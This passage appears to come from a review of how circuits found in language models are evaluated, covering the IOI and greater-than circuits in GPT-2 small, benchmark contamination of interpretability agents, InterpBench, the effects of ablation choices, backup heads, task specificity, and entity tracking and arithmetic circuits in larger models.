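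For IOI, these tests cover only GPT-2 small, and only the heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. The published circuit therefore determines both where the methods search and which position and token signals they search for.

### Agents that may already know the answer

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what each component does. Some now give this job to AI agents, and published circuits seem to offer a convenient test, because an agent's explanations can be compared with those of the people who studied the circuit. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a test from six published analyses and examined what it measures.

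| Model | Task | Published groups | Components to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms | 3 | 8 heads |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 2 | 8 heads and 4 MLP blocks |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 6 | 18 heads |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 heads |
| GPT-2 medium | Coloured objects | 3 | 27 heads |
| Llama-7B | Tracking which object is in which box | 4 | 64 heads |

The agent is built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It gets 20 prompts for the task and studies one component at a time. It can look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens, patch the component, and write new prompts for these experiments. In each round, it interprets the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses, and chooses what to test next. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups the components that seem to do the same job. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-5 matches each of the agent's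 explanations to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

The agent did fairly well but rarely matched a published analysis completely. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and explained each component in one step, did about as well. Only the agent could test its ideas on new prompts, but this did not raise its score because the judge saw only the final explanations.

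Some of the agent's apparent mistakes came from the published analyses. An earlier study of IOI in Pythia-160M had labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head, but the agent did not find that pattern consistently in its experiments. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The head may be more regular on IOI prompts, but the label is at least too simple, and an agent that accurately reports the irregularity loses marks. Both systems also found several heads in the box-tracking circuit that did not consistently match their published descriptions.

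Claude could also give much of one answer from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed heads by number and function. Its list includes every head that Wang and colleagues classify as a name mover, S-inhibition, induction, duplicate-token or previous-token head, but it wrongly puts two heads in the duplicate-token class. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit.

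Claude's recall of the task was hard to detect from its work. It did not say that it recognised the task, its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and it still got some heads wrong. It could also sometimes guess the mechanism for a task it did not recall. Given only the box-tracking prompts, it proposed a mechanism close to the published one. Well-known tasks such as IOI are a particularly poor test for AI agents because each new paper on them adds to the text from which later models can learn the answer.

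Haklay and colleagues then tested whether Claude was relying on memory or on the experiments. They scrambled the results of each experiment and blended them with the real ones:

result shown to Claude = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy on IOI fell sharply once α went above 0.7, for both the agent and the simpler system. If Claude were only reciting what it remembered, accuracy should have stayed high even at α = 1, where the results are pure noise, so memory alone can't explain their performance. At lower noise levels accuracy hardly changed, which could be because Claude filled gaps from memory or because it could still see the pattern in the data. The test also doesn't show how much memory helps when the results are clean. Accuracy would drop in the same way if a model remembered the circuit but trusted the data when the two plainly conflicted.

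Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative measure that doesn't use the published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model's output. For each pair of heads, they exchange the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, those that determine what it writes. They use the average change in the model's predictions as the distance between the two heads. They then score a grouping from −1 to 1, with a high score when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

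On IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups scored −0.28, and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. On the acronym task, the agent's best run scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published groups. The measure covered all but one of the six analyses, greater-than. In four of those five, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones. The exception was IOI in Pythia-160M, the task with the disputed head.

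The measure applies only to attention heads and assesses how they are grouped, so heads could be grouped well but described wrongly. It also starts from the published list of heads, so any head missing from that list is left out. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### Models built to contain a known circuit

Researchers can build a model whose algorithm they already know instead of using a published circuit. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, takes a short program written in a language called RASP and sets a transformer's weights so that it runs the program. The correct circuit follows from the program, so researchers don't have to discover it first.

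*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains why Tracr models are a poor stand-in for trained networks. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of the available space. They also keep every feature separate, while trained networks are thought to store many features in overlapping directions. A method could succeed on a Tracr model by relying on these properties and fail on a trained one.

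InterpBench is their attempt at something more realistic. It is a collection of 86 small transformers, 85 of which carry out Tracr programs, while the last performs IOI. Gupta and colleagues train each network to follow a known algorithm:

1. They assign each step of the algorithm to particular components of the network.
2. They run the algorithm on one input but replace the result of one step with its value from another input. They make the same replacement in the network and penalise it if its output differs from the algorithm's.
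3. They replace the outputs of components that have no assigned step, and penalise the network if this changes its answer.

Gupta and colleagues added the last step to an existing training method. Without it, a network can give perfect answers even when unassigned components compute part of them. If the algorithm is 3x + 2, for instance, the assigned component might compute only part of the sum, while unassigned components compute the rest.

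The trained networks look more natural than Tracr's. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed almost as they are in an ordinarily trained network, and ACDC behaves more similarly on those two networks than on Tracr's and the ordinary one. The trained networks also make differences between methods clearer. Earlier tests on published circuits and a few Tracr models had found little difference between ACDC and an older method, subnetwork probing. On 16 InterpBench models, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, and plain EAP did badly.

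Part of that result may come from the way Gupta and colleagues made the networks. The gradients were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained until they passed every replacement test. Subnetwork probing and plain EAP both rely on gradients, so they may have been at a disadvantage that they wouldn't have in an ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues also say that the known circuits may not be entirely correct, because some components outside them matter under zero ablation, though not under mean ablation. However, many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

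The networks are even less realistic in what they do. Each one performs a single small algorithm, while even GPT-2 small has to predict all kinds of text with the same components. The InterpBench model for IOI has six layers of four heads, and its three-step circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses it, and copies the other one. The circuit has no backup or negative heads, so testing ACDC on it would not reveal the method's tendency to miss negative heads, as the published GPT-2 circuit did.

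Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in such simple models won't give faithful results in the most advanced ones. A result from Mueller and colleagues counts against this. On a model they constructed with a known IOI circuit, exact patching had an area under the curve of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of a random ranking, while EAP scored 0.73. But on IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching had the best score. Too few examples may explain some of its failure on the constructed model. Exact patching was also an exception, since EAP and EAP-IG did well on both tests.

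## How much of the simple tasks the known circuits explain

Many tests of new methods use the published IOI circuit as the right answer, so it matters how much of the task that circuit explains. Its score of 87 per cent suggests that it explains most of the task, but only if a circuit with a high score accounts for what the model does, the model does the task in only one way, and the circuit is specific to that task rather than used for everything the model does. Results from 2026 cast doubt on all three assumptions. Most of these results concern IOI, because researchers have tested the greater-than circuit much less.

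### The errors that circuits correct

GPT-2 small sometimes ranks the wrong name higher, and an account of how it does IOI should cover those cases too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, sorted prompts by whether the full model gets them right, then measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group. They counted only the two names as possible answers, and the model ranked the wrong one higher on 884 of 100,000 test prompts.

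The table shows results for IOI under mean ablation. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning find circuits automatically. Edge Pruning uses training to choose which connections to keep.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Model's correct answers matched | Model's errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
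| Edge Pruning | About 260 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Because there are only two possible answers, a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right name instead. Random guessing would reproduce half of the errors. Each of the four circuits reproduces fewer than half, so it corrects most of the model's mistakes.

GPT-2 small's errors are so rare that a single overall score can hide a failure to reproduce them. A rule that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1 per cent of the prompts without reproducing one error.

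All three automatic methods chose connections by how well the circuit matched the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not by whether the circuit gave right answers. This included prompts where the model was wrong, but the model got only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts wrong, so its errors had little influence on the result. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

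Errors might also be harder to reproduce because the model's margin between the two names is small when it makes them. A small difference between circuit and model can reverse the answer if the logit for "John" is only 0.2 above the logit for "Mary", but not if "Mary" is ahead by 3.5. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers whose margins were within 0.1 logits of theirs. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors.

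If close calls were the whole explanation, a circuit would match the errors and the correct answers paired with them equally often. The published circuit matched 14.8 per cent of the errors and 94.9 per cent of the paired correct answers. Across all four circuits and three kinds of ablation, the match rate was higher for correct answers in all twelve cases, by at least 21.6 percentage points.

Results varied more on other tasks. On the science questions in MIB, pairing by margin removed much of the gap. For one Llama circuit, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0 to 46.7 per cent when the comparison included only answers with narrow margins, below its 54.9 per cent agreement on errors. On a task that involved completing a Python function's documentation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4 per cent of the errors and 65.6 per cent of the correct answers. A circuit can therefore reproduce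 errors about as well as correct answers, though the IOI circuits do not.

Greater-than was not part of this study because GPT-2 small's most probable ending on the standard prompts is always valid, so there are no errors for a circuit to reproduce. But the greater-than circuit explains some of the model's failures on other prompts, such as those in which Hanna and colleagues reversed the start and end of the war.

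### Where the missing IOI errors come from

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the published circuit leaves out. That circuit keeps each head active only at a particular position. The induction heads, for example, are active only at the second "John". The researchers chose from 3,574 other combinations of head and position, repeatedly adding those that reproduced more errors, with penalties for losing correct answers and for making the circuit larger.

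The final version added 63 combinations to the original 26, more than tripling the circuit's size. On 26,000 new prompts, it reproduced 75.1 per cent of the model's 225 errors, up from 14.2 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent. Total agreement hardly changed, because the larger circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers.

To check whether adding any 63 combinations would have helped, they also tried random additions of the same kind, which reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of the errors. Raising the score of the repeated name by an amount that made as many correct answers wrong reproduced only 20.4 per cent. The selected heads must therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

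Part of that information comes from the object in the sentence. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara", but the model ranks "Courtney" higher. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads collect from the object's position with what they would have collected if the object had been "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to affect the answer largely by changing how strongly the model suppresses the repeated name, though the researchers couldn't tell which property of the object matters.

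Separately, five heads in the first layer, operating at the recipient's name, change how strongly the later name movers attend to it. Changing only this part of the computation reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The procedure "drop the name that occurs twice" treats all objects and names alike, so it explains neither effect. The omitted heads may also help explain ronakrm's finding that the model does much worse with some pairs of names than with others.

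These results also support the published circuit. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads into the name movers of the original circuit, that circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Most of these errors can therefore pass through the route that Wang and colleagues described. The circuit includes parts of the model that do cause its answers, but it leaves out some of the inputs that lead those parts to produce errors.

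Even with the added heads, the circuit is an incomplete explanation. It fails to reproduce a quarter of the errors, and every MLP block stayed active throughout. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the researchers' limit of 0.5. The researchers describe reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer as the model for a different reason.

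### How the score changes with the test

The type of ablation also affected these results. With resample ablation, the published circuit reproduced 40.6 per cent of the errors instead of 15.2, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2 per cent and its faithfulness to 0.64. Optimal ablation learns the replacement values that bring the circuit's output closest to the model's. With it, the circuit had its best overall fit and matched nearly every correct answer, but it reproduced its lowest share of the errors, 10.0 per cent.

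Miller and colleagues had shown in 2024 how far such choices can move the original 87 per cent. Depending on the method, the IOI circuit's score ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent. Apart from the type of ablation, they found that:

- Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies lowered the score.
- Averaging over more sentences to get the replacement values raised it.
- Prompts that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John") scored higher than prompts that name the recipient first.

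The percentage also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 150, which average 112.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures for the IOI circuit with the second, including tens of thousands of per cent on a few prompts. Such values can arise when the model barely prefers either name, because the divisor is then close to zero.

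There was no standard procedure for making these choices. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that each had used a different combination. They also tested two other published circuits, which were similarly sensitive to these choices.

The size of a circuit also depends on how faithful it has to be. Many researchers stop at 80 or 85 per cent faithfulness, and the last few per cent can require far more of the model. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports results for an ordinarily trained model with GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. The circuit found by EAP-IG for IOI needed 4,000 connections to reach 90 per cent and 16,000, about half the model, to reach 95 per cent. The circuit for greater-than needed 8,000 to reach 95 per cent.

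The specially trained version needed only 2,000 connections to reach 95 per cent on either task. A comparison at 80 or 85 per cent on IOI would have shown no difference, because both versions needed the same number of connections at those levels. These figures are upper limits on circuit size, since EAP-IG only estimates which connections matter and a better method might find smaller circuits. They show that the size of "the circuit for IOI" depends on how much it is required to explain.

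Bad replacement values can make a test of a circuit useless. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit of 189 heads for learning from examples in the prompt. Testing it requires replacing the outputs of about a thousand other heads. When the replacement values were too far from those heads' normal outputs, the residual stream became so unlike what later layers normally receive that the test could no longer rank one set of heads above another. With better values, the circuit outperformed the full model, while a random set of heads did badly.

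### Whether backup heads really step in

Wang and colleagues call eight heads "backup name movers", which suggests that these heads are idle until the name movers fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no head needs to switch on. In their account, the later heads always respond to the name movers' signal, partly by working against it, and ablation removes that signal.

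An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these accounts, because it compares only two conditions, with the component and without it. Ahmad and colleagues instead changed the signal gradually. They measured each change as a dose, using the values that a component takes on the original prompt and on its counterfactual:

dose = (replacement value − midpoint of the two values) / (half of original value − half of counterfactual value)

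A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, and −1 gives it its counterfactual value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, which removes whatever distinguishes the two prompts. For example, if a component's value is 5 on the original prompt and 1 on the counterfactual, the midpoint is 3, so a replacement value of 3.4 is a dose of 0.4 / 2, or 0.2. On another pair of prompts, where the values are 3.5 and 2.5, the same replacement is a dose of 0.8 and removes little. Setting the component to zero gives doses of −1.5 and −6, both well beyond the counterfactual.

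Standard ablations therefore do something different to every prompt, which may be one reason faithfulness varies so much between prompts. For mean ablation on IOI, the typical dose was close to 0 for name movers 9.6 and 9.9. But the dose was outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40 per cent of prompt pairs for 9.6 and 8 per cent for 9.9.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later component contributes to the right answer at each dose, and found that a straight line often fits:

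contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Suppose a head has a baseline of 0.3 and a slope of −0.5. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, it contributes −0.2, slightly favouring the wrong answer. When the name movers are ablated, the dose is 0 and the head contributes 0.3. A researcher who only ablates would see the head start to favour the right answer, even though its baseline and slope have not changed.

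They developed this account mainly on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, where 68 of 81 later components followed such a line. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven of the ten followed a line with a negative slope, so these heads helped the right answer more as the name movers' signal weakened.

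Head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the next steepest was −0.13. This fits the earlier finding by McDougall and colleagues that 10.7 suppresses whatever the model is about to repeat. The other negative name mover, 11.10, first seemed to be an exception because its response was curved. The response became a straight line when the researchers also controlled 10.7, so the curve had come from 10.7's effect on 11.10.

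The account is strong for head 10.7 but weaker for the eight heads that Wang and colleagues called backups. Six of these are in layers 10 and 11. Four of the six followed the rule, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, and the other two, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. The remaining two backups, 9.0 and 9.7, couldn't respond in this experiment because they are in the same layer as the name movers that the researchers varied.

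A straight line between −1 and 1 also doesn't rule out every kind of switching. Ahmad and colleagues correctly predicted responses at doses they hadn't used to fit the lines, but those doses lay between the fitted ones. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might have predicted the responses equally well. Beyond −1, most heads' responses departed from the line.

If the account is right, the later heads are part of how the intact model does IOI, and it would be wrong to describe them as inactive until the name movers are ablated. An ablation would still make the name movers look less important than they are.

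### One task, several mechanisms

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompts, which gives a single circuit even if the model handles some of the prompts differently. Rai and colleagues tested such a case in their work on data-driven circuit discovery. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B with a set of prompts in which half were sums and half asked which object was in a given box. The resulting circuits contained 5 per cent of the model's connections.

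| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit failed on the other task's prompts, so the model apparently does the two tasks differently. But a single circuit found using mixed prompts did well on both. Of its connections, 28 per cent were in both separate circuits, 15 per cent were only in the sums circuit, 55 per cent were only in the boxes circuit, and 2 per cent were in neither. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two, which could not be seen from its high faithfulness.

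The same thing could happen unintentionally within one task. To check, Rai and colleagues wrote several variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
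|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. The box task largely determines this total because it supplied 101 of the pairs, but the rate for IOI was even lower, at 3 of 21. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants transferred in both directions.

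Some variants that differ in wording or length do share a circuit, though. In all three models, circuits transferred both ways for every pair of repeated-sequence variants and for three of the five addition pairs.

A transfer that works in only one direction is hard to interpret. Rai and colleagues say one mechanism may include the other, or two different mechanisms may partly overlap. They count only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. One of these pairs, which appeared in every model they tested, came from replacing names with letters, as in "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person".

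In GPT-2 small, the name circuit had a faithfulness of 0.56 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On the name prompts, the letter circuit had a faithfulness of 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The two circuits shared 30 per cent of the connections that appeared in either. Even two circuits found from separate halves of the same set of prompts shared only 58 per cent, so nearly half of the connections can differ when the task stays the same.

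EAP-IG itself causes some of the variation. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found from giver-first prompts scored 0.85 on a mixture of both name orders, while the circuit found from that mixture scored only 0.73. If EAP-IG found the best circuit of a given size, the mixture's own circuit would have scored at least as high as the other. Exact patching, which Rai and colleagues also used for IOI in GPT-2 small, gives more reliable evidence. Circuits found with it also failed to transfer from names to letters and from letters to names, scoring 0.62 and 0.65, compared with 0.90 and 0.94 for the variants' own circuits.

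### How name order changes the IOI circuit

Exact patching also showed a difference between the two name orders. In the table, each row is a circuit and each column is a set of test prompts.

| Circuit found on | Recipient first ("Mary and John ... John") | Giver first ("John and Mary ... John") |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient-first prompts | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Giver-first prompts | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The giver-first circuit works for both orders, but the recipient-first circuit works well only on recipient-first prompts. One mechanism could serve both orders, with the recipient-first prompts revealing only part of it. Or the giver-first circuit could contain more than one mechanism, as the circuit for sums and boxes did.

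Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoided averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, works backwards from the heads that directly affect the answer:

1. Choose a head and a token that it attends to strongly.
2. Split the residual stream into the contributions of all earlier components, and split each contribution into the directions that this head uses to decide where to attend.
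3. Remove the most influential pieces one at a time until the attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those signals.

This needs only one ordinary run of the model and no counterfactual prompt. Franco and colleagues then grouped the circuits by how many connections and directions they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording of the sentence made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped mainly by wording.

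Both of GPT-2's groups use name mover 9.9, but that head receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes a matching signal at the final "to", and 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the recipient comes first, the signals have vaguer labels about repetition and parallel structure.

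The groups would differ somewhat even if Wang and colleagues' account were complete. Their position signal must differ between the two orders because it has to steer the name movers towards the second name in one and the first name in the other. The new evidence is that different components and directions are involved, and that the route for giver-first prompts may identify the recipient partly by its place in the pair, rather than only by avoiding the repeated name.

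The labels are the weakest part of this evidence. A language model wrote them from examples of text that produced each signal, and in another check, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that fitted better than chance. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. Their method explains only why heads attend where they do, so they don't trace what makes an MLP block produce a signal. The grouping by name order doesn't depend on the labels, and it agrees with the transfer results and with the difference in faithfulness that Miller and colleagues found between the two orders.

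One response to this variety is to group the prompts before looking for circuits. Rai and colleagues estimated which connections matter for each prompt, grouped prompts with similar patterns, and found one circuit per group. In all seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit had transferred to the other, the grouping mostly separated the two variants without using any labels. In four of these pairs, the circuits also clearly specialised in one variant or the other. But for pairs where a circuit had transferred in at least one direction, the groups were no more informative than random ones. The method can detect large differences in mechanism, but it can't yet determine how many mechanisms a task has.

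### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit that works on every prompt for a task might still explain little about that task if the model needs the same components for everything. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including IOI, in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 per cent of components with the highest estimated importance. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They then did the same with individual MLP neurons.

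Consistency here is the share of a typical prompt's selection that the task's circuit covers. The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average fall from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. If these falls are 60 and 40 points, the gap is 20 points. A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts its accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit does on average.

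| | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, relevance patching | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Removing the circuit for one task damaged the other tasks almost as much as that one. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders gave results similar to those for neurons.

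In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which is common in heads that aren't useful for a given prompt. The other two attend to relevant words regardless of the task. These components look general-purpose, although the researchers did not work out what the MLP blocks do.

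Addition was partly an exception. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components in both circuits from those in only one. Removing the components that were only in addition's circuit cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the unshared components either hurt other tasks at least as much or had little effect on any task.

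Removing the neuron-level circuit for IOI left accuracy on the task unchanged, which was unusual. The reason may be that IOI depends mainly on attention heads, as it seems to in GPT-2 small, but the study doesn't test this.

The small specificity gap may also reflect the methods as much as the models, since these circuits depended more on the attribution method than on the task. In the two Gemma models, more than 93 per cent of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP blocks. If a method gives high scores to the same blocks on every task, its circuits will overlap even if each task also uses some components of its own. Relevance patching gave a somewhat larger gap, but it was still small.

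The results don't carry over directly to the two standard circuits, because none of the five models was GPT-2 small and greater-than was not among the tasks. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks out of the IOI circuit, which removes the most widely shared components from the comparison. Some of the remaining heads do seem specific to IOI, as *Beyond Patching* found, but others, such as two of the induction heads, are also used for greater-than.

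A circuit can share components with other circuits without being wrong. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour parts that a model can reuse, because they help it handle new situations. A shared induction head still helps cause the answer in IOI, but listing the head doesn't explain what is particular to either task. To explain that, a researcher has to know what information the head passes on and what later components do with it.

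The distinction matters to anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by altering a circuit. Li and Subramani warn that editing a weight matrix to change one behaviour may disturb others that depend on the same matrix. This is less of a risk with methods that adjust a particular direction in the model's activations, because one component can carry different information in different directions.

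## What is known about harder tasks

A task that a language model does easily can still be hard for circuit research. In IOI, the prompt is short and contains the answer, which is one token long. Harder tasks lack one or more of these advantages. Some require knowledge stored in the model's weights, such as the capital of Texas. Some require an intermediate result that isn't in the text. Longer prompts add positions at which each component may do something different. When the model generates several tokens, each one becomes part of the input for the next.

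Counterfactual prompts also become harder to find. Replacing an exam question about sociology with another question changes the topic, the wording and the right answer at once. In response, some researchers isolate a simpler part of the task, and others trace one prompt at a time without a counterfactual.

The table lists five tasks in rough order of how much they add to IOI.

| Task | Example | What it adds | Main model studied |
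|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object in a box | "Box F contains the" | Seven possible answers in a longer prompt | LLaMA-7B |
| Arithmetic | "226 - 68 =" | An answer that the model must compute | Llama3-8B |
| Multiple choice | An exam question with four lettered options | Knowledge, and matching an answer to its letter | Chinchilla 70B |
| Two-step facts | "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" | Knowledge and an unstated intermediate step | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
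| Rhyming couplets | A second line that rhymes with "grab it" | An answer many tokens long | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

### Finding what a box contains

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies entity tracking, or keeping track of the things a text mentions. Each prompt lists seven objects in seven lettered boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ..."), and the model has to say what one box contains. LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing among the seven objects.

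Prakash and colleagues used path patching on 300 prompts to find a circuit of 90 attention heads. They then removed the heads that made less than 1 per cent difference, which left 72 in four groups.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The first mention of the box's letter | Attend to their own part of the sentence |
| Position detectors | 20 | The letter in the question | Find the position of the right object |
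| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | Pass that position on |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | Attend to the object and copy it |

Four heads act at more than one position, so the 72 entries cover 67 different heads. In their test of AI agents, Haklay and colleagues report that the circuit has 64 heads.

The detectors and transmitters could carry the box's letter, the object or the object's position. To find out which, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another. In a shortened example, the first prompt has a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. The second prompt has other objects and letters, and the question is about its third box. Activations from some heads in the second prompt are then patched into the first. If those heads carry the object, the model should give the second prompt's answer.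 If they carry the position, it should answer "cross", the third object in the first prompt. Most of the detectors (14 of 20) and transmitters (5 of 7) carry the position, while all 40 value fetchers carry the object. The position signal in IOI works similarly.

With all other heads ablated, the circuit matched the full model's accuracy of 66 per cent, while random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right. But the circuit is incomplete, because the full model has other heads that can partly replace the position transmitters. Removing the transmitters cut the circuit's accuracy to 2 per cent, but the full model's only to 23 per cent. Every MLP block stayed active in these tests. Prakash and colleagues couldn't establish what the structure readers do, and named them after their attention patterns.

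The prompts also leave out the hardest part of entity tracking, because no object moves from one box to another. The circuit explains how the model looks up a fixed pairing in a list, but not how a model updates that list when the story changes.

The same circuit also appeared in versions of the model that were trained further. One of them, Goat-7B, received further training only in arithmetic but still got 82 per cent of the box prompts right. The original circuit alone scored 73 per cent in Goat-7B, whose own circuit was much larger, at 175 heads. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of Goat's value fetchers into LLaMA-7B, LLaMA's accuracy rose to Goat's level. Much of the improvement therefore lay in a step that the original model already performed.

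### Arithmetic as a collection of rough rules

In arithmetic, as in greater-than, the model has to work out an answer that isn't in the prompt. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, the largest of them Llama3-70B. Most of its detailed results come from Llama3-8B. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226 - 68 =", and the study included only prompts that the model answered correctly.

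Nikankin and colleagues patched every head and MLP block at every position, with random sums such as "21 + 17 =" as counterfactuals. Only a few heads mattered, and each copied information from one number or from the operator to the last position. The MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produced the answer. As a check, they trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards.

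Within those MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for a faithful circuit. Many of them follow a rough rule. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers in the prompt and often pass information to later layers without favouring particular answers.

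Several rough rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose three neurons are active for "226 - 68 =", and each adds 1 to the logits of certain numbers. The first does this for numbers from 150 to 180, the second for numbers from 140 to 165, and the third for numbers ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three increases. The last two rules are invented for this example. The neurons in the greater-than circuit combine in the same way.

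Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their program for matching neurons to types of rule classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They conclude that the heuristics together account for most of the model's accuracy, and that the model neither follows a general procedure such as column addition nor simply retrieves memorised sums.

Two of the figures come from measures that are less strict than they look. The program accepted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the prompts covered by a rule, so a neuron can depart from its rule fairly often. The whole circuit's faithfulness of 0.96 compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, so a circuit can score well on a prompt even if a wrong number has a slightly higher logit than the right one.

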